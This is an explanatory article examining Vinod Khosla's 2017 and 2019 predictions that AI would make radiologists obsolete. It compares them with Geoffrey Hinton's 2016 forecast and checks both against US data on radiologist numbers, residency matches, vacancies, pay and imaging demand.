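# Vinod Khosla's 2017 claim that radiologists would soon be obsolete

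## What did Khosla say about radiologists, when and where?

In spring 2017 the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla told the American broadcaster CNBC that the job "of the radiologist will be obsolete in five years". The quotation appears in *Rad AI, a startup that helps radiologists save time on report generation* (2024), Creative Collaboration's reprint of a TechCrunch story. In June 2019, at a conference in Toronto, Khosla said that radiologists still practising ten years later would be "killing patients every day". The two statements, which writers often merge, predict different things by different dates. The deadline for the 2017 statement (the five-year claim) was spring 2022, and the deadline for the 2019 statement (the ten-year claim) is June 2029.

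Khosla became famous as the founding chief executive of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker. He then spent decades as a venture capitalist, first at Kleiner Perkins and later at his own firm, Khosla Ventures, according to MIT Technology Review's *More Phones, Fewer Doctors* (2014). He has no medical training, which he regards as an advantage because he thinks large innovations come from outside an industry.

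A radiologist is a physician who interprets medical images such as X-rays, CT and MRI scans, reports on them, advises other doctors and sometimes performs image-guided procedures. Of these tasks, interpreting images was the one that looked easy to automate. Deep learning, the method behind the advances in image recognition after 2012, is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. A developer gathers many images labeled, for example, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and doesn't have to describe what pneumonia looks like. The network predicts a label for each image, and the training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error.

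Radiology seemed especially well suited to machine learning because hospitals already held huge stores of digital scans. Obermeyer and Emanuel argued that radiologists focus largely on digitized images that can go straight into an algorithm, according to a summary of their article in Health Imaging's *3 ways machine learning will disrupt radiology*. Harvard's *The role of radiologists in the days of AI*, a student essay from November 2017, called the field "a perfect testing ground".

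The best-known early result came after the five-year claim. In November 2017 a Stanford group released CheXNet, an algorithm that could diagnose up to 14 conditions from chest X-rays and did better on pneumonia than expert radiologists working alone, according to Stanford Engineering's *Can an algorithm diagnose pneumonia better than a radiologist?* A year later Rajpurkar and colleagues, in the same line of work, reported an algorithm that classified abnormalities on chest X-rays about as well as practising radiologists. Both results cover only chest X-rays. Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital raised a broader objection in a talk covered by AuntMinnie's *AI will bring doctors and machines together in radiology*. He was answering the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2016 had predicted that the specialty had five to ten years left, and pointed out that reading images is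 only one of a radiologist's duties.

### The statements in order

Khosla's argument began with doctors in general. In *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?*, a January 2012 TechCrunch essay, he imagined software called "Dr. A" that would first give second opinions and eventually replace the average physician. He doubted that a phone would need more than 10 to 15 years to give a far more accurate opinion than that physician. He expected the best 10 or 20% of doctors to stay on for at least two decades, partly to help improve the software.

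In September 2016 he expanded this into a 110-page paper, "20-percent doctor included". The title refers to his guess that machines would take over about 80% of what doctors do. He added in the summary, Khosla Ventures' *"20 Percent Doctor Included" & Dr. Algorithm*, that this did not mean 80% of physicians. He expected the change to take a few decades, and thought the next decade would "mostly see systems providing 'bionic assist'", meaning software that strengthens a doctor's own skills, so doctors would still be working with such software in 2026.

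About seven months later, in an interview with CNBC's Chrissy Farr, he predicted that radiologists would be obsolete within five years. The interview was for *Sequenced*, a podcast from the genetic testing company Color Genomics. Jiang's *Full Transcript*, which introduces the episode on the company's website, mentions that Farr also wrote about it for CNBC, so reports that credit "a podcast" and reports that credit CNBC almost certainly refer to the same conversation. A reference list in UCLA Health's *Radiology meets artificial intelligence* (2017) dates Farr's article to 7 April 2017. The article's headline refers only to "some doctors" becoming obsolete, but its web address mentions radiologists.

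Khosla repeated the idea in June 2017, on a panel that MIT hosted in San Francisco. VentureBeat's *Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace human oncologists* reported that he thought human radiologists would not exist in five years, but this is the reporter's paraphrase, so his wording is less certain. The direct quotations are about cancer doctors: "I can't imagine why a human oncologist would add value". The paraphrase is also stronger than the CNBC quotation, since a job can be obsolete while people still hold it.

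By October 2017 he sounded more cautious about timing. Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)* (2017) quotes him as saying, "I call everything I write speculation, not prediction". He compared medicine to the mobile phone, which by his count took seven generations to get from a 20-pound box in his car to the iPhone. At two to three years a generation, he estimated that medicine would need 20 years, "give or take 10", and he thought it was still in the first generation. He remained confident about radiology, however, and said of software from the Israeli company Zebra Medical Vision, "we will see better results than a radiologist and way faster".

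These positions are compatible if radiology goes first and the rest of medicine follows, and his slides from the following years support that reading. *20% doctor included* (Khosla, 2019), a presentation dated March 2019, lays out eight stages from v0 (2017) to v7 (2036). Algorithms that read images "better than the average radiologist" arrive in v1, dated 2020. Algorithms do not handle most imaging, testing and diagnosis until "v5++", which on his calendar means 2030 or later. So three months before the Toronto speech, he was allowing about ten years between algorithms outperforming the average radiologist and taking over the work. He had also already pushed his dates back, since *2030*, an earlier undated version of the slides, put v1 at 2017 and v5 at 2025. Both versions include the line "I will be wrong on the specifics but directionally right".

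Khosla then gave the closing keynote at the Super Session of the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for science-based start-ups, in Toronto in June 2019. TechCrunch's report on it is available in a syndicated copy from DP Tribune, *Why Vinod Khosla thinks radiologists still practicing in 10 years will be 'causing deaths'*. Khosla said that "radiologists are toast", that radiology "shouldn't be a job", and that in a decade radiologists would "be causing deaths, because [they] choose to practice". He added that the time for being polite was over.

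Khosla's most famous sentence, that "any radiologist to plans to practice in ten years" would be killing patients, was published with a wording error. Trade papers corrected it differently. AuntMinnie's *Venture capitalist* printed "who continues to practice in 10 years", while Walter, in *Radiologists working in 10 years will be 'killing patients'*, wrote of any radiologist "still practicing in 10 years". Both cite TechCrunch, so the variants are not independent recollections of the speech, and the difference does not change the meaning of the claim.

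The confusion over the number of years matters more. TechCrunch noted that Khosla's forecast for radiologists had grown from five years to ten, and that he said the longer figure included the time doctors and the public would need to accept the technology. He gave oncologists 15 years. DOTmed then reported that his timeline in general was now "more like 15 years", and TechCrunch wrote in its 2024 story that he had revised the radiologist forecast to as long as 15. The original report doesn't support that revision, because the figure he gave for radiologists was ten years.

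Khosla discussed slow adoption again in *Vinod Khosla and Lisa Weiner Intrator on Deep Tech Health*, a conversation from about early 2020. He said that almost nobody still expected humans to beat AI at anything based on images, but that a great breakthrough probably takes five to seven years to reach 5% of physicians and 10 to 15 years to reach 80%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the five-year claim if that claim was about what hospitals would be doing in 2022.

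### When did he first say "killing patients"?

The sources suggest that Khosla made the "killing patients" remark in June 2019, though some accounts date it to 2017. It does not appear in reports of his 2017 remarks or in Axios' *The big picture* (2018), which covered his views that June and said only that computers could possibly take over the whole specialty. The Creative Destruction Lab's write-up of his keynote at its first Super Session, on 7 June of an earlier year, says he advised medical schools to recruit for emotional intelligence, but does not mention radiologists causing deaths. When reporters looked back for precedents in 2019, they found his "obsolete" remark.

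Khosla later gave an earlier date for the claim and worded it differently. On 25 July 2026, he told start-up founders in San Francisco that he had said it "in 2015 or 2016" and that it had brought him "such a backlash". In the transcript, Terra's *Vinod Khosla* (2026), his version of the claim is that any radiologist "practicing without using AI" is "killing people with diagnostic errors every day".

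He may have said something similar in private, or at an event that no reporter covered, but his dates in that talk are unreliable. He went on to say that about two years earlier the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had stopped accepting papers showing that AI beats humans. In early 2020 he had told recognisably the same story, but placed it in the previous year.

The added condition makes this a different claim. In the 2019 version, radiologists cause harm by choosing to practise at all, and the remedy is for the job to end. In the 2026 version, they cause harm by refusing to use a tool. The 2019 accusation therefore applies to radiologists who do assisted reading (interpreting the scan with an AI system's output at hand and signing the report), but the 2026 one does not. The tense has also changed, from a forecast about 2029 to an accusation against people working in 2015 or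 2016, when hardly any radiologist had such a tool.

Khosla has not softened his position. In the same talk he described a Stanford study of complex diagnoses in which doctors alone were right 73% of the time, AI alone 88%, and doctors who could consult the AI 76%. He concluded that doctors make the AI worse. "Out of that MRI scanner should come a diagnosis, not an image," he said, with the image kept as a backup. He was describing autonomous reading, in which the system issues the result and no radiologist looks at the scan. So the condition is probably a slip of memory, though it makes his old claim far easier to defend.

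### His reasons, and his money

Khosla traces his interest to a skiing accident. He tore a knee ligament just before Christmas, took one MRI to three surgeons and got three different recommendations. "There's one right answer," he told Xconomy. He has told the story many times since. It is a fair complaint about medicine but a weaker argument about radiologists. By his account, the surgeons disagreed about treatment, and they could have recommended different operations while agreeing on what the scan showed.

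The shortage of doctors in India, where Khosla grew up, fits his argument better. He had looked into charitable work there, and he told the heart surgeon Toby Cosgrove in a 2019 conversation, transcribed by Khosla Ventures, that even with hundreds of billions of dollars he could see no way to match the American ratio of doctors to patients within 25 to 30 years. He said an Indian patient might wait a week for a radiologist's report, while software could deliver one almost at once. This is a strong case for using AI where no radiologist is available, but it does not by itself show that an available radiologist does harm.

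Khosla supports his argument with evidence of diagnostic error. His 2019 slides cite an estimate that more than 40,000 patients in American intensive care units may die from a misdiagnosis each year, and a study of 100 diagnostic errors that found faulty thinking contributed to 74% of them. Neither figure is about radiologists, and the study of 100 errors involved internists, the specialists in general adult medicine. Trials would be needed to show whether machines reading scans alone would make fewer errors than radiologists, and his slides cite none.

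Khosla's remaining reason is cost. He told Xconomy that anything based on computing is "near zero cost eventually", whereas much of medicine has been getting more expensive and harder to access. By 2026 he was saying that medical expertise should cost $2 an hour instead of $400.

Khosla also had a financial interest in the market he was promoting. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in Zebra, the company he praised in 2017 for offering to read any image in India for a dollar, and an editor's note in the interview disclosed the stake. The 2019 slides list Zebra among five imaging companies in the firm's portfolio. These investments don't make his forecasts insincere, since investors tend to buy what they believe in and he had been making the general argument since 2012.

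In May 2024 Khosla's firm led a $50 million funding round for Rad AI, which sells radiologists a tool that drafts their reports, on the theory that they spend most of their time documenting findings rather than looking at images. Its chief executive, Doktor Gurson, said that about a third of American health systems used its products. The investment depends on there still being radiologists to buy the tool. Khosla told the founders in 2026 that his firm had decided three or four years earlier to back AI "workers, not tools for workers", and that it applied the rule uniformly. Rad AI looks like an exception, although he conceded in the same talk that the firm invests in some administrative software for doctors.

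### What would have to be true

The five-year claim can mean two things. VentureBeat understood "obsolete" to mean that the job would be gone. For that to be true by spring 2022, AI systems had to be reading every common kind of scan autonomously, with the approval of hospitals and regulators, and somebody else had to have taken over radiologists' advice and procedures. "Obsolete" could also mean only that something better exists, in which case radiologists could all have kept their jobs. AI would still have had to outperform them by that date across their ordinary work, not just on chest X-rays.

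The ten-year claim is about deaths, so employment figures cannot settle it. It will be true in June 2029 only if patients are dying because a radiologist read their scans, and would have lived if a machine had read them alone. That requires an autonomous system that the hospital could have used instead, and that is more accurate than the radiologist on ordinary patients by enough to change who survives. Since the 2019 wording makes no exception for radiologists who use AI, the comparison must be between the machine alone and the radiologist with the machine. The 2026 wording requires only a comparison between radiologists who use AI and radiologists who don't. The claim also implies that radiologists will still be working in 2029, seven years after Khosla had expected the job to be obsolete.

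## How does the claim compare with Hinton's 2016 forecast, and why are the two paired?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and said that people should stop training new ones. A few months later Khosla made a similar-sounding forecast, but about the occupation rather than the software's performance. He predicted that the radiologist's job would be obsolete within five years. Hinton's ten years ran out in late 2026, more than four years after Khosla's deadline.

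### What Hinton said

Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks. He made the forecast at a 2016 conference in Toronto, which Data Skeptic's *Are radiologists being replaced by AI?* identifies as "Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He said people should stop training radiologists "now" because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo them within five years. DOTmed quotes him from the video as saying that the software would do so because it would "get a lot more experience".

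Hinton then added a qualification, quoted in a 2024 New Republic essay by a doctor training in radiology: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Retellings often drop some or all of this. The *Geoffrey Hinton* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online list of failed forecasts, puts his deadline at 2021 and marks the case closed. In *Premature Autopsy*, an excerpt from his 2026 book, the physician Robert Wachter quotes the five-year forecast and the remark about having plenty of radiologists, but replaces the mention of ten years with an ellipsis.

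The missing words explain why Hinton thought it safe to stop training radiologists even if the machines arrived later than he predicted. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, and often one or two more for a subspecialty. If the country had stopped taking trainees in 2016, new radiologists would have kept arriving until the early 2020s. Under the ten-year forecast, existing radiologists would then have had to manage without recruits until the machines were ready.

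In Mukherjee's (2017) New Yorker article *AI versus MD*, Hinton repeats the coyote comparison and the forecast of five years, possibly ten. "I said this at a hospital," Hinton told Mukherjee. "It did not go down too well." In 2026 Hinton still remembered the setting as a hospital lecture, but the economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, recalls him on stage with Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers, and says neither objected. Sutton nods in the video, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Hinton probably made the forecast in both places and got a worse reception at the hospital.

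### The two forecasts side by side

| | Hinton, 2016 | Khosla, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | The radiologist's job will be obsolete |
| Deadline | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Spring 2022 |
| Advice | Stop training radiologists | None in the CNBC quotation |
| Expertise | Machine learning | Computing and investment |
| Interest | Worked for Google as well as his university | Invested in medical imaging companies |
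| How to score it | Compare software with radiologists on ordinary scans | See whether the job has gone, or whether something better exists |

Hinton also had a personal interest in medical imaging. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, an article about two essays he and the physician David Naylor published in 2018, he said that his first wife had died of ovarian cancer and that his second wife had another form of cancer. He complained that different radiologists measure the same irregular tumour slightly differently, which makes its growth hard to follow over several months, whereas software would at least be consistent.

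Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was well placed to make the prediction. But the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, on regulators and insurers, and on how many scans doctors would order, and Hinton had no special knowledge of these. A reader could therefore accept his prediction and still reject his advice. *Prediction Machines*, a book that Gans co-wrote after the conference, listed five jobs that would remain for people in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling the machines. It left open whether radiologists or some other specialists would do these jobs.

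Khosla's claim can't be split into a prediction and a prescription, as Gans splits Hinton's. If "obsolete" means gone, Khosla had to be right about the software and also about everything Gans counts as part of the prescription. Hinton's prediction could therefore come true while Khosla's failed, but the reverse is hard to imagine.

Hinton's forecast is still hard to score because he never said what he meant by "better". One commenter in the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed checking in November 2026 whether radiologists had become "completely replaceable", legal requirements aside, which is a stricter test than Hinton's words require. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, a study prompted by his five-year deadline, used a narrower test, the "rapid reporting" part of the British qualifying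 exam. Candidates have 35 minutes to interpret 30 X-rays and must get at least 27 right. This is one of the exam's three parts, and it includes no CT or MRI scans.

The answer for 2026 depends on a similar choice of test. Knowable Magazine says Hinton was right that AI would match or exceed physicians' performance, but wrong about jobs. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, points out that most systems look for a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. Hinton has a good case if AI is judged on individual findings, but a weaker one if it must produce a complete report on whatever the scan shows.

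### Why people put them together

The obvious reason for pairing Hinton and Khosla is that both made five-year forecasts about radiology, within months of each other. The Creative Destruction Lab also hosted both men in Toronto, Hinton in 2016 and Khosla in 2019. That connection is a little misleading, since it was Khosla's 2017 statement, not his Toronto speech, that resembled Hinton's.

Few authors cite both. *An evaluation of information online on artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Mulryan, Ni Chleirigh and colleagues, 2022) quotes Khosla's five-year claim, misspelling his name, and attributes Hinton's advice to an unnamed "AI pioneer". It notes that many such deadlines had passed with little use of AI in interpretation and no sign of radiologists being replaced, and expresses concern about the effect on recruitment. The paper appeared in April 2022, the month Khosla's five years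 were up. Boys Who Cried AI also lists both men, but its Khosla entry is about his 2012 essay on doctors in general. The entry gives him a deadline of 2022, although the essay allowed up to 15 years.

Hinton appears more often without Khosla, and writers cite his forecast to argue quite different things. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites it as a reason to doubt that AI able to do nearly all human work will arrive soon. The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work* (2018) pairs him with the computer scientist Andrew Ng and argues that machines take over tasks more readily than jobs. An editorial by two Indiana University authors, covered in Health Imaging's *'Simply not replicable'*, groups him with IBM's Watson software as a case of overestimating how quickly change would come. The headline of Jones (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*,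 contrasts his advice with a shortage of 600 imaging "techs" in the San Francisco area, but techs operate the scanners, and Hinton's forecast was not about them.

Dieter Enzmann (2017), a professor of radiology at UCLA, attacked Khosla's claim as "simplistic extrapolation of early achievements" without mentioning Hinton. He quoted a Google vice president who thought that replicating a radiologist's day would take thousands of algorithms, so opinions differed within Google, where Hinton worked.

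The forecast closest to Khosla's came from Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist who helped design the Affordable Care Act, rather than from Hinton. According to Mulryan and colleagues, Emanuel told the American College of Radiology's 2016 meeting that computers would replace radiologists in four to five years, which is nearly Khosla's five-year claim, made a year earlier. He was more careful in an article with Obermeyer that year, which said machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists", as quoted in Langlotz's *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (2019). That prediction is compatible with many radiologists keeping their jobs.

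The radiologist Langlotz dates the peak of the hype to 2016 and names Ng as one of its sources, citing his forecast in The Economist that AI would replace radiologists sooner than their executive assistants. Ng is better known for a tweet of 15 November 2017, reproduced by BigDATAwire (2017). He asked, "Should radiologists be worried about their jobs?" and announced that his Stanford group's CheXNet had beaten radiologists at detecting pneumonia. His question made no dated prediction that could be proved wrong. But six months later, as Synced (2018) reported, his group trained a new network on 40,561 bone X-ray images and found that it did worse than the best radiologist on elbows, forearms, hands, upper arms and shoulders. The biologist Lior Pachter publicly pointed out the contrast with the earlier tweet.

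### Hinton's revisions

Hinton has revisited his forecast several times. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. In May 2025 he told Steve Lohr of The New York Times by email that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025) reprints long extracts from Lohr's article. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* quotes his new forecast that a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would do most of the interpretation.

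Two months later, in the interview transcribed as Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton said he had expected AI to interpret most images by about 2021, "with radiologists just checking up on them", and had been wrong "by about a factor of three". He attributed this partly to the conservatism of the medical profession. When the interviewer worked out that this meant 2031, Hinton would not commit to that year, saying he would be foolish to be exact after getting it so wrong once.

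He gave his fullest explanation in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He said that demand for health care is elastic, so when AI makes each scan cheaper to interpret, doctors order more of them. The number of radiologists therefore need not fall, even if each scan takes less labour. He also admitted that he had not known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the work on a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

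That admission is hard to reconcile with the 2025 email. If Hinton believed that radiologists only interpreted scans, then his forecast about image analysis was a forecast about the whole job, and he was not setting their other duties aside. His advice to stop training radiologists also makes more sense if he believed this. The clarification looks like hindsight, though his 2016 prediction by itself is consistent with it.

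Khosla has been less willing than Hinton to concede error. He attributed his longer 2019 deadline to slow acceptance. Hinton has used that excuse too, but he has also said that he misunderstood the job and the market, and both objections apply to Khosla's five-year claim. Khosla's 2026 wording, which applies only to radiologists who don't use AI, brings him close to his critics, since Enzmann was already reporting in 2017 the catchphrase that radiologists who use AI, not AI itself, would replace radiologists.

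The two men still largely agree about scan reading. Hinton expects AI to eventually do nearly all of it, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases. He thinks radiologists will keep doing the rest of their work, and when asked whether there would be more or fewer of them, he said he didn't know.

### Did the forecasts put students off?

The predictions worried some students and trainees. In December 2017 Ng shared a letter from a doctor three years into specialist training who asked, "Should I quit and do something else?" Axios' *Should this radiology student quit school?* (2017) reported the exchange. The trainee who wrote for The New Republic knew "at least a few people" who had chosen other careers because of the predictions. Langlotz says the claims made medical students hesitate, and *Phronesis of AI in radiology* (2018) says media coverage of job losses discouraged future trainees.

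Wachter writes that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology residency positions (the training posts required to become a specialist) in 2020, because students had decided that the field was too risky. By 2024, he adds, the number of American students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled. But he gives no figure from before 2016, so the 41% does not show a fall, and he offers no evidence that AI was the reason. If the forecasts did deter students, the effect wore off while Hinton was still predicting that machines would catch up.

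Surveys address the question more directly. Mulryan and colleagues cite four, published in 2019 and 2020, including a national survey of Canadian students and a study across several British medical schools. They conclude that the apparent threat from AI makes students less likely to consider radiology. They also describe opinions in the North American and European studies as mixed, and report that students with some exposure to AI and radiology were more positive. Students' stated intentions are weaker evidence than their actual choices, and a general fear of AI cannot be attributed to Hinton or Khosla in particular.

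Mulryan and colleagues also say that residency applications fell in response to concerns about radiology's future, but they cite a 2014 article, so any decline it recorded came before both forecasts.

Their own study suggests that a student who looked up the question in early 2021 would have found mostly reassurance. They ran 34 search phrases through Google, took the first two pages of results for each, and had two senior radiologists classify the 248 relevant web pages. About 43% were positive about AI's effect on radiology, which could mean more jobs or better care, and 3% were negative. Radiologists wrote more of these pages than any other group, and radiologists also classified them, so the results may be somewhat too positive.

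Some radiologists still worry that the forecasts will deter students from the specialty, even though the deadlines have passed. *Attracting the next generation of radiologists*, a statement by the European Society of Radiology, lists replacement by AI among the misconceptions that recruiters should correct. Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), fears that the hype may still discourage students and worsen the shortage of radiologists. *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?* (2021) points out that if AI is going to replace radiologists, students should at some point start choosing other specialties, so whether deterring them does harm depends on the forecast being wrong.

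## What happened to demand for radiologists?

Demand for radiologists in the United States rose. In spring 2022, when the five years in Khosla's claim ended, the country had more radiologists than in 2017 and was training more. Two-thirds of respondents to a survey that year said their organisation was short of staff. Khosla was wrong if he meant that the job would be gone by then.

### Radiologists and residency positions

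The best count near the deadline comes from a Yale study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The number of practising radiologists rose 12%, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022. The population grew almost as fast, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. If growth was steady, there were about 36,600 radiologists in 2017.

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez of Fortune that the number of active radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, but the article names no dataset. His figure fits the Yale numbers, which work out at about 1% a year. But the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, the research arm of the American College of Radiology (ACR), found growth of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to its director's ACR article on the workforce. The institute counted 37,482 radiologists enrolled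 to treat Medicare patients in 2023, close to the Yale total, so the two sources differ mostly on how many there were at the start. Herpfer's 10% is reasonable but may be too low.

Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown 55% since Hinton's forecast, "to more than 400 radiologists", according to Lohr (2025) in the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. That implies about 260 radiologists in 2016. Stempniak's trade summary, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, misreported the total as "up to 400". Mayo Clinic Platform's *Mayo Clinic radiology leads in AI use* confirms the total but not the growth rate. Mayo's radiology staff grew at least three times as fast as the profession, so it is a poor guide to the national trend. Still, a hospital system with more than 250 AI models and a 40-person AI team in its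 radiology department kept hiring radiologists.

The National Resident Matching Program matches American medical graduates to residency positions each March. Its *Results and Data 2017 Main Residency Match* (2017) lists 1,053 positions in diagnostic radiology, of which 16 went unfilled. A table in AuntMinnie (2026) lists 1,129 positions for 2022, with one unfilled, and 1,239 for 2026, with 25 unfilled. These totals exclude a few dozen positions open only to physicians with earlier training.

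The figure of 1,208 positions for 2025 is correct but often mislabeled. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, first published by the magazine Works in Progress in September 2025, calls it a record "across all radiology specialties", but it covers only diagnostic radiology. Adding interventional radiology (image-guided procedures) and the physician-only positions brings the total to 1,449, the number the Yale group used. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) gives 1,478 for both branches in 2026, a 5% increase, but that total appears to omit the physician-only positions and shouldn't be compared with the 1,449.

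Students kept applying to radiology programmes. In 2014 only 88.3% of diagnostic programmes had filled their first-year positions, and by 2018 all of them had, according to AuntMinnie's *New data from Match 2018 underscore radiology's rebound* (2018). The applicant pool has shrunk recently, to 15.5% below its 2023 level, according to slides from the programme directors' association, APDR. Even so, 1,741 people applied for second-year diagnostic positions in 2026, up from 1,497 in 2017.

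Robert Wachter said that American graduates filled only 41% of radiology positions in 2020, but seniors at American MD-granting schools filled 70% of the diagnostic positions in 2017. Either their interest fell sharply within three years, which would be hard to reconcile with the 2018 recovery, or Wachter was counting a different group of positions.

### Vacancies and pay

In a 2022 survey by the ACR and a practice managers' association, 67% of responding radiologists said their organisation was understaffed. Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey* reported a share of 69% a year later. About half of employers' searches for radiologists in 2023 ended without a hire, according to recruiters' figures in Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

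Newer vacancy counts come from RadBoard, a recruiting site for radiologists. The version of the Fortune article dated 4 May 2026 gives about 4,333 listings in March and an average of 130 days to fill each one. The version dated 19 July gives 7,469 listings in May, with 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. A real increase of 72% in two months is hard to believe. The two versions are also hard to reconcile, because if a typical job takes 130 days to fill, far more than a fifth of the open ones should be over 60 days old. RadBoard probably began collecting listings from more places. Both counts suggest plenty of vacancies, but they don't establish a trend.

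Medscape, a website for doctors, reported that radiologists' average pay rose 9% to $571,000 in 2025, which implies about $524,000 for 2024. Mousa gives $520,000 for 2025, 48% above the 2015 average, but her figure is probably for 2024 because it is so close to the one Medscape's data implies for that year. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third from 2015 to 2024, so pay rose by about a tenth in real terms before the 2025 increase.

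| United States | 2017 | 2022 | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practising radiologists | About 36,600 (estimate) | 38,306 | 37,482 (2023, a different count) |
| Diagnostic residency positions offered | 1,053 | 1,129 | 1,239 (2026) |
| Diagnostic residency positions filled | 1,037 | 1,128 | 1,214 (2026) |
| Respondents who called their organisation understaffed | No comparable figure | 67% | 69% (2023) |
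| Average pay | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | $571,000 (2025) |

### How much imaging do doctors order?

Radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Fortune, which cited the journal of the American College of Radiology (ACR). The ACR article reports that imaging has grown faster than the number of radiologists.

This was not obvious in 2017. Imaging per 1,000 Medicare enrollees rose from 3,873 in 2003 to 4,422 in 2008, but then fell to 3,410 by 2016, according to AuntMinnie's *CT bucks trend of flat imaging use rates*. Imaging rates for younger patients with commercial insurance followed a similar path. When Khosla made his claim, the average patient had been getting fewer scans for several years, although CT was an exception.

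### The projections to 2055

The Neiman Institute has projected both the supply of radiologists and the use of imaging. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many radiologists will leave each year and how many trainees will replace them. It projects 25.7% more radiologists in 2055 than in 2023 if the number of residency positions stays at its 2024 level, and 40.3% more if that number keeps growing. The ACR article projects a 20.9% increase if no positions are added and radiologists keep leaving at the higher rate seen since the pandemic.

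*Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Drake and colleagues, 2025) estimates future demand by applying current rates of imaging use to the expected population. It projects that imaging will grow by 16.9% to 26.9% by 2055, depending on the type of scan. If recent changes in use per person continue until 2030, the projections range from a 5.6% fall to a 45.2% rise.

Dividing imaging by radiologists shows what this means for the shortage:

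- With supply up 20.9% and use per person constant, each radiologist in 2055 would have between 3% less and 5% more to read than in 2023. The shortage would stay about where it is.
- With supply up 40.3%, each would have 10% to 17% less, and the shortage would ease.
- With supply up 20.9% and recent trends in use continuing to 2030, the result could be anything from 22% less work to 20% more.

The institute concluded that the shortage will neither worsen nor improve much "without effective action", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage*. Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* reported that some radiologists doubt anyone can forecast their labour market 30 years ahead.

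A bigger problem with using these studies against Khosla is that neither lists AI among its inputs. Lohr cites the projected growth in the workforce as a sign that radiologists are still in demand, but the supply model includes only trainees and departures, so it would project the same growth even if AI took over every scan next year.

### Why did demand rise while AI improved?

The amount of imaging grew, and AI did not take over enough of the work to make up for it. These need separate explanations.

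Population growth accounts for some of the extra imaging. The Yale ratios imply that the American population grew by about 8% between 2010 and 2022, too little to explain a 25% rise in case loads over seven years. Ageing also adds to imaging, since people aged 65 and over account for 30% of it, according to a Radiological Society of North America estimate cited by Diagnostic Imaging. But even if that age group had grown by a fifth, it would have added only about six percentage points to the rise. The second Neiman study attributes 73% to 88% of future growth to population, largely because it holds each person's use of imaging constant.

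If the 25% figure is right, much of the recent increase must therefore come from more scans per patient. Eric Christensen, who led both projections, told Issue Number One, a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, that imaging can be "a diagnostic shortcut" for an emergency doctor with no time for a full examination. According to the same article, emergency and primary care doctors order scans to reduce their legal risk. This evidence is testimony about motives, and the article doesn't include measurements of how many scans each motive produces.

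Mousa gives the same economic explanation as Hinton did in 2026, that doctors order more scans when scans become faster or cheaper. She cites the switch from film to digital images as a precedent. At Vancouver General Hospital, the switch raised radiologists' productivity by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Nobody lost a job, and American imaging per insured patient rose 60% from 2000 to 2008. A radiologist and former UCLA professor replied in the comments at Works in Progress that the growth in CT and MRI was well under way before hospitals went digital. The fall in Medicare imaging after 2008 is also hard to explain on her account, since the images were still digital.

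Hinton's version also requires AI to have made interpretation cheaper, and there is little sign of that so far. According to Issue Number One, around 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, while Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% used it at all. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist who calls himself an optimist about AI, said that it "adds work" because he has to check its output. AI may have increased demand in another way. Lohr reports that the makers of CT and MRI scanners use it to take images faster, which lets hospitals produce more scans but doesn't help anyone read them.

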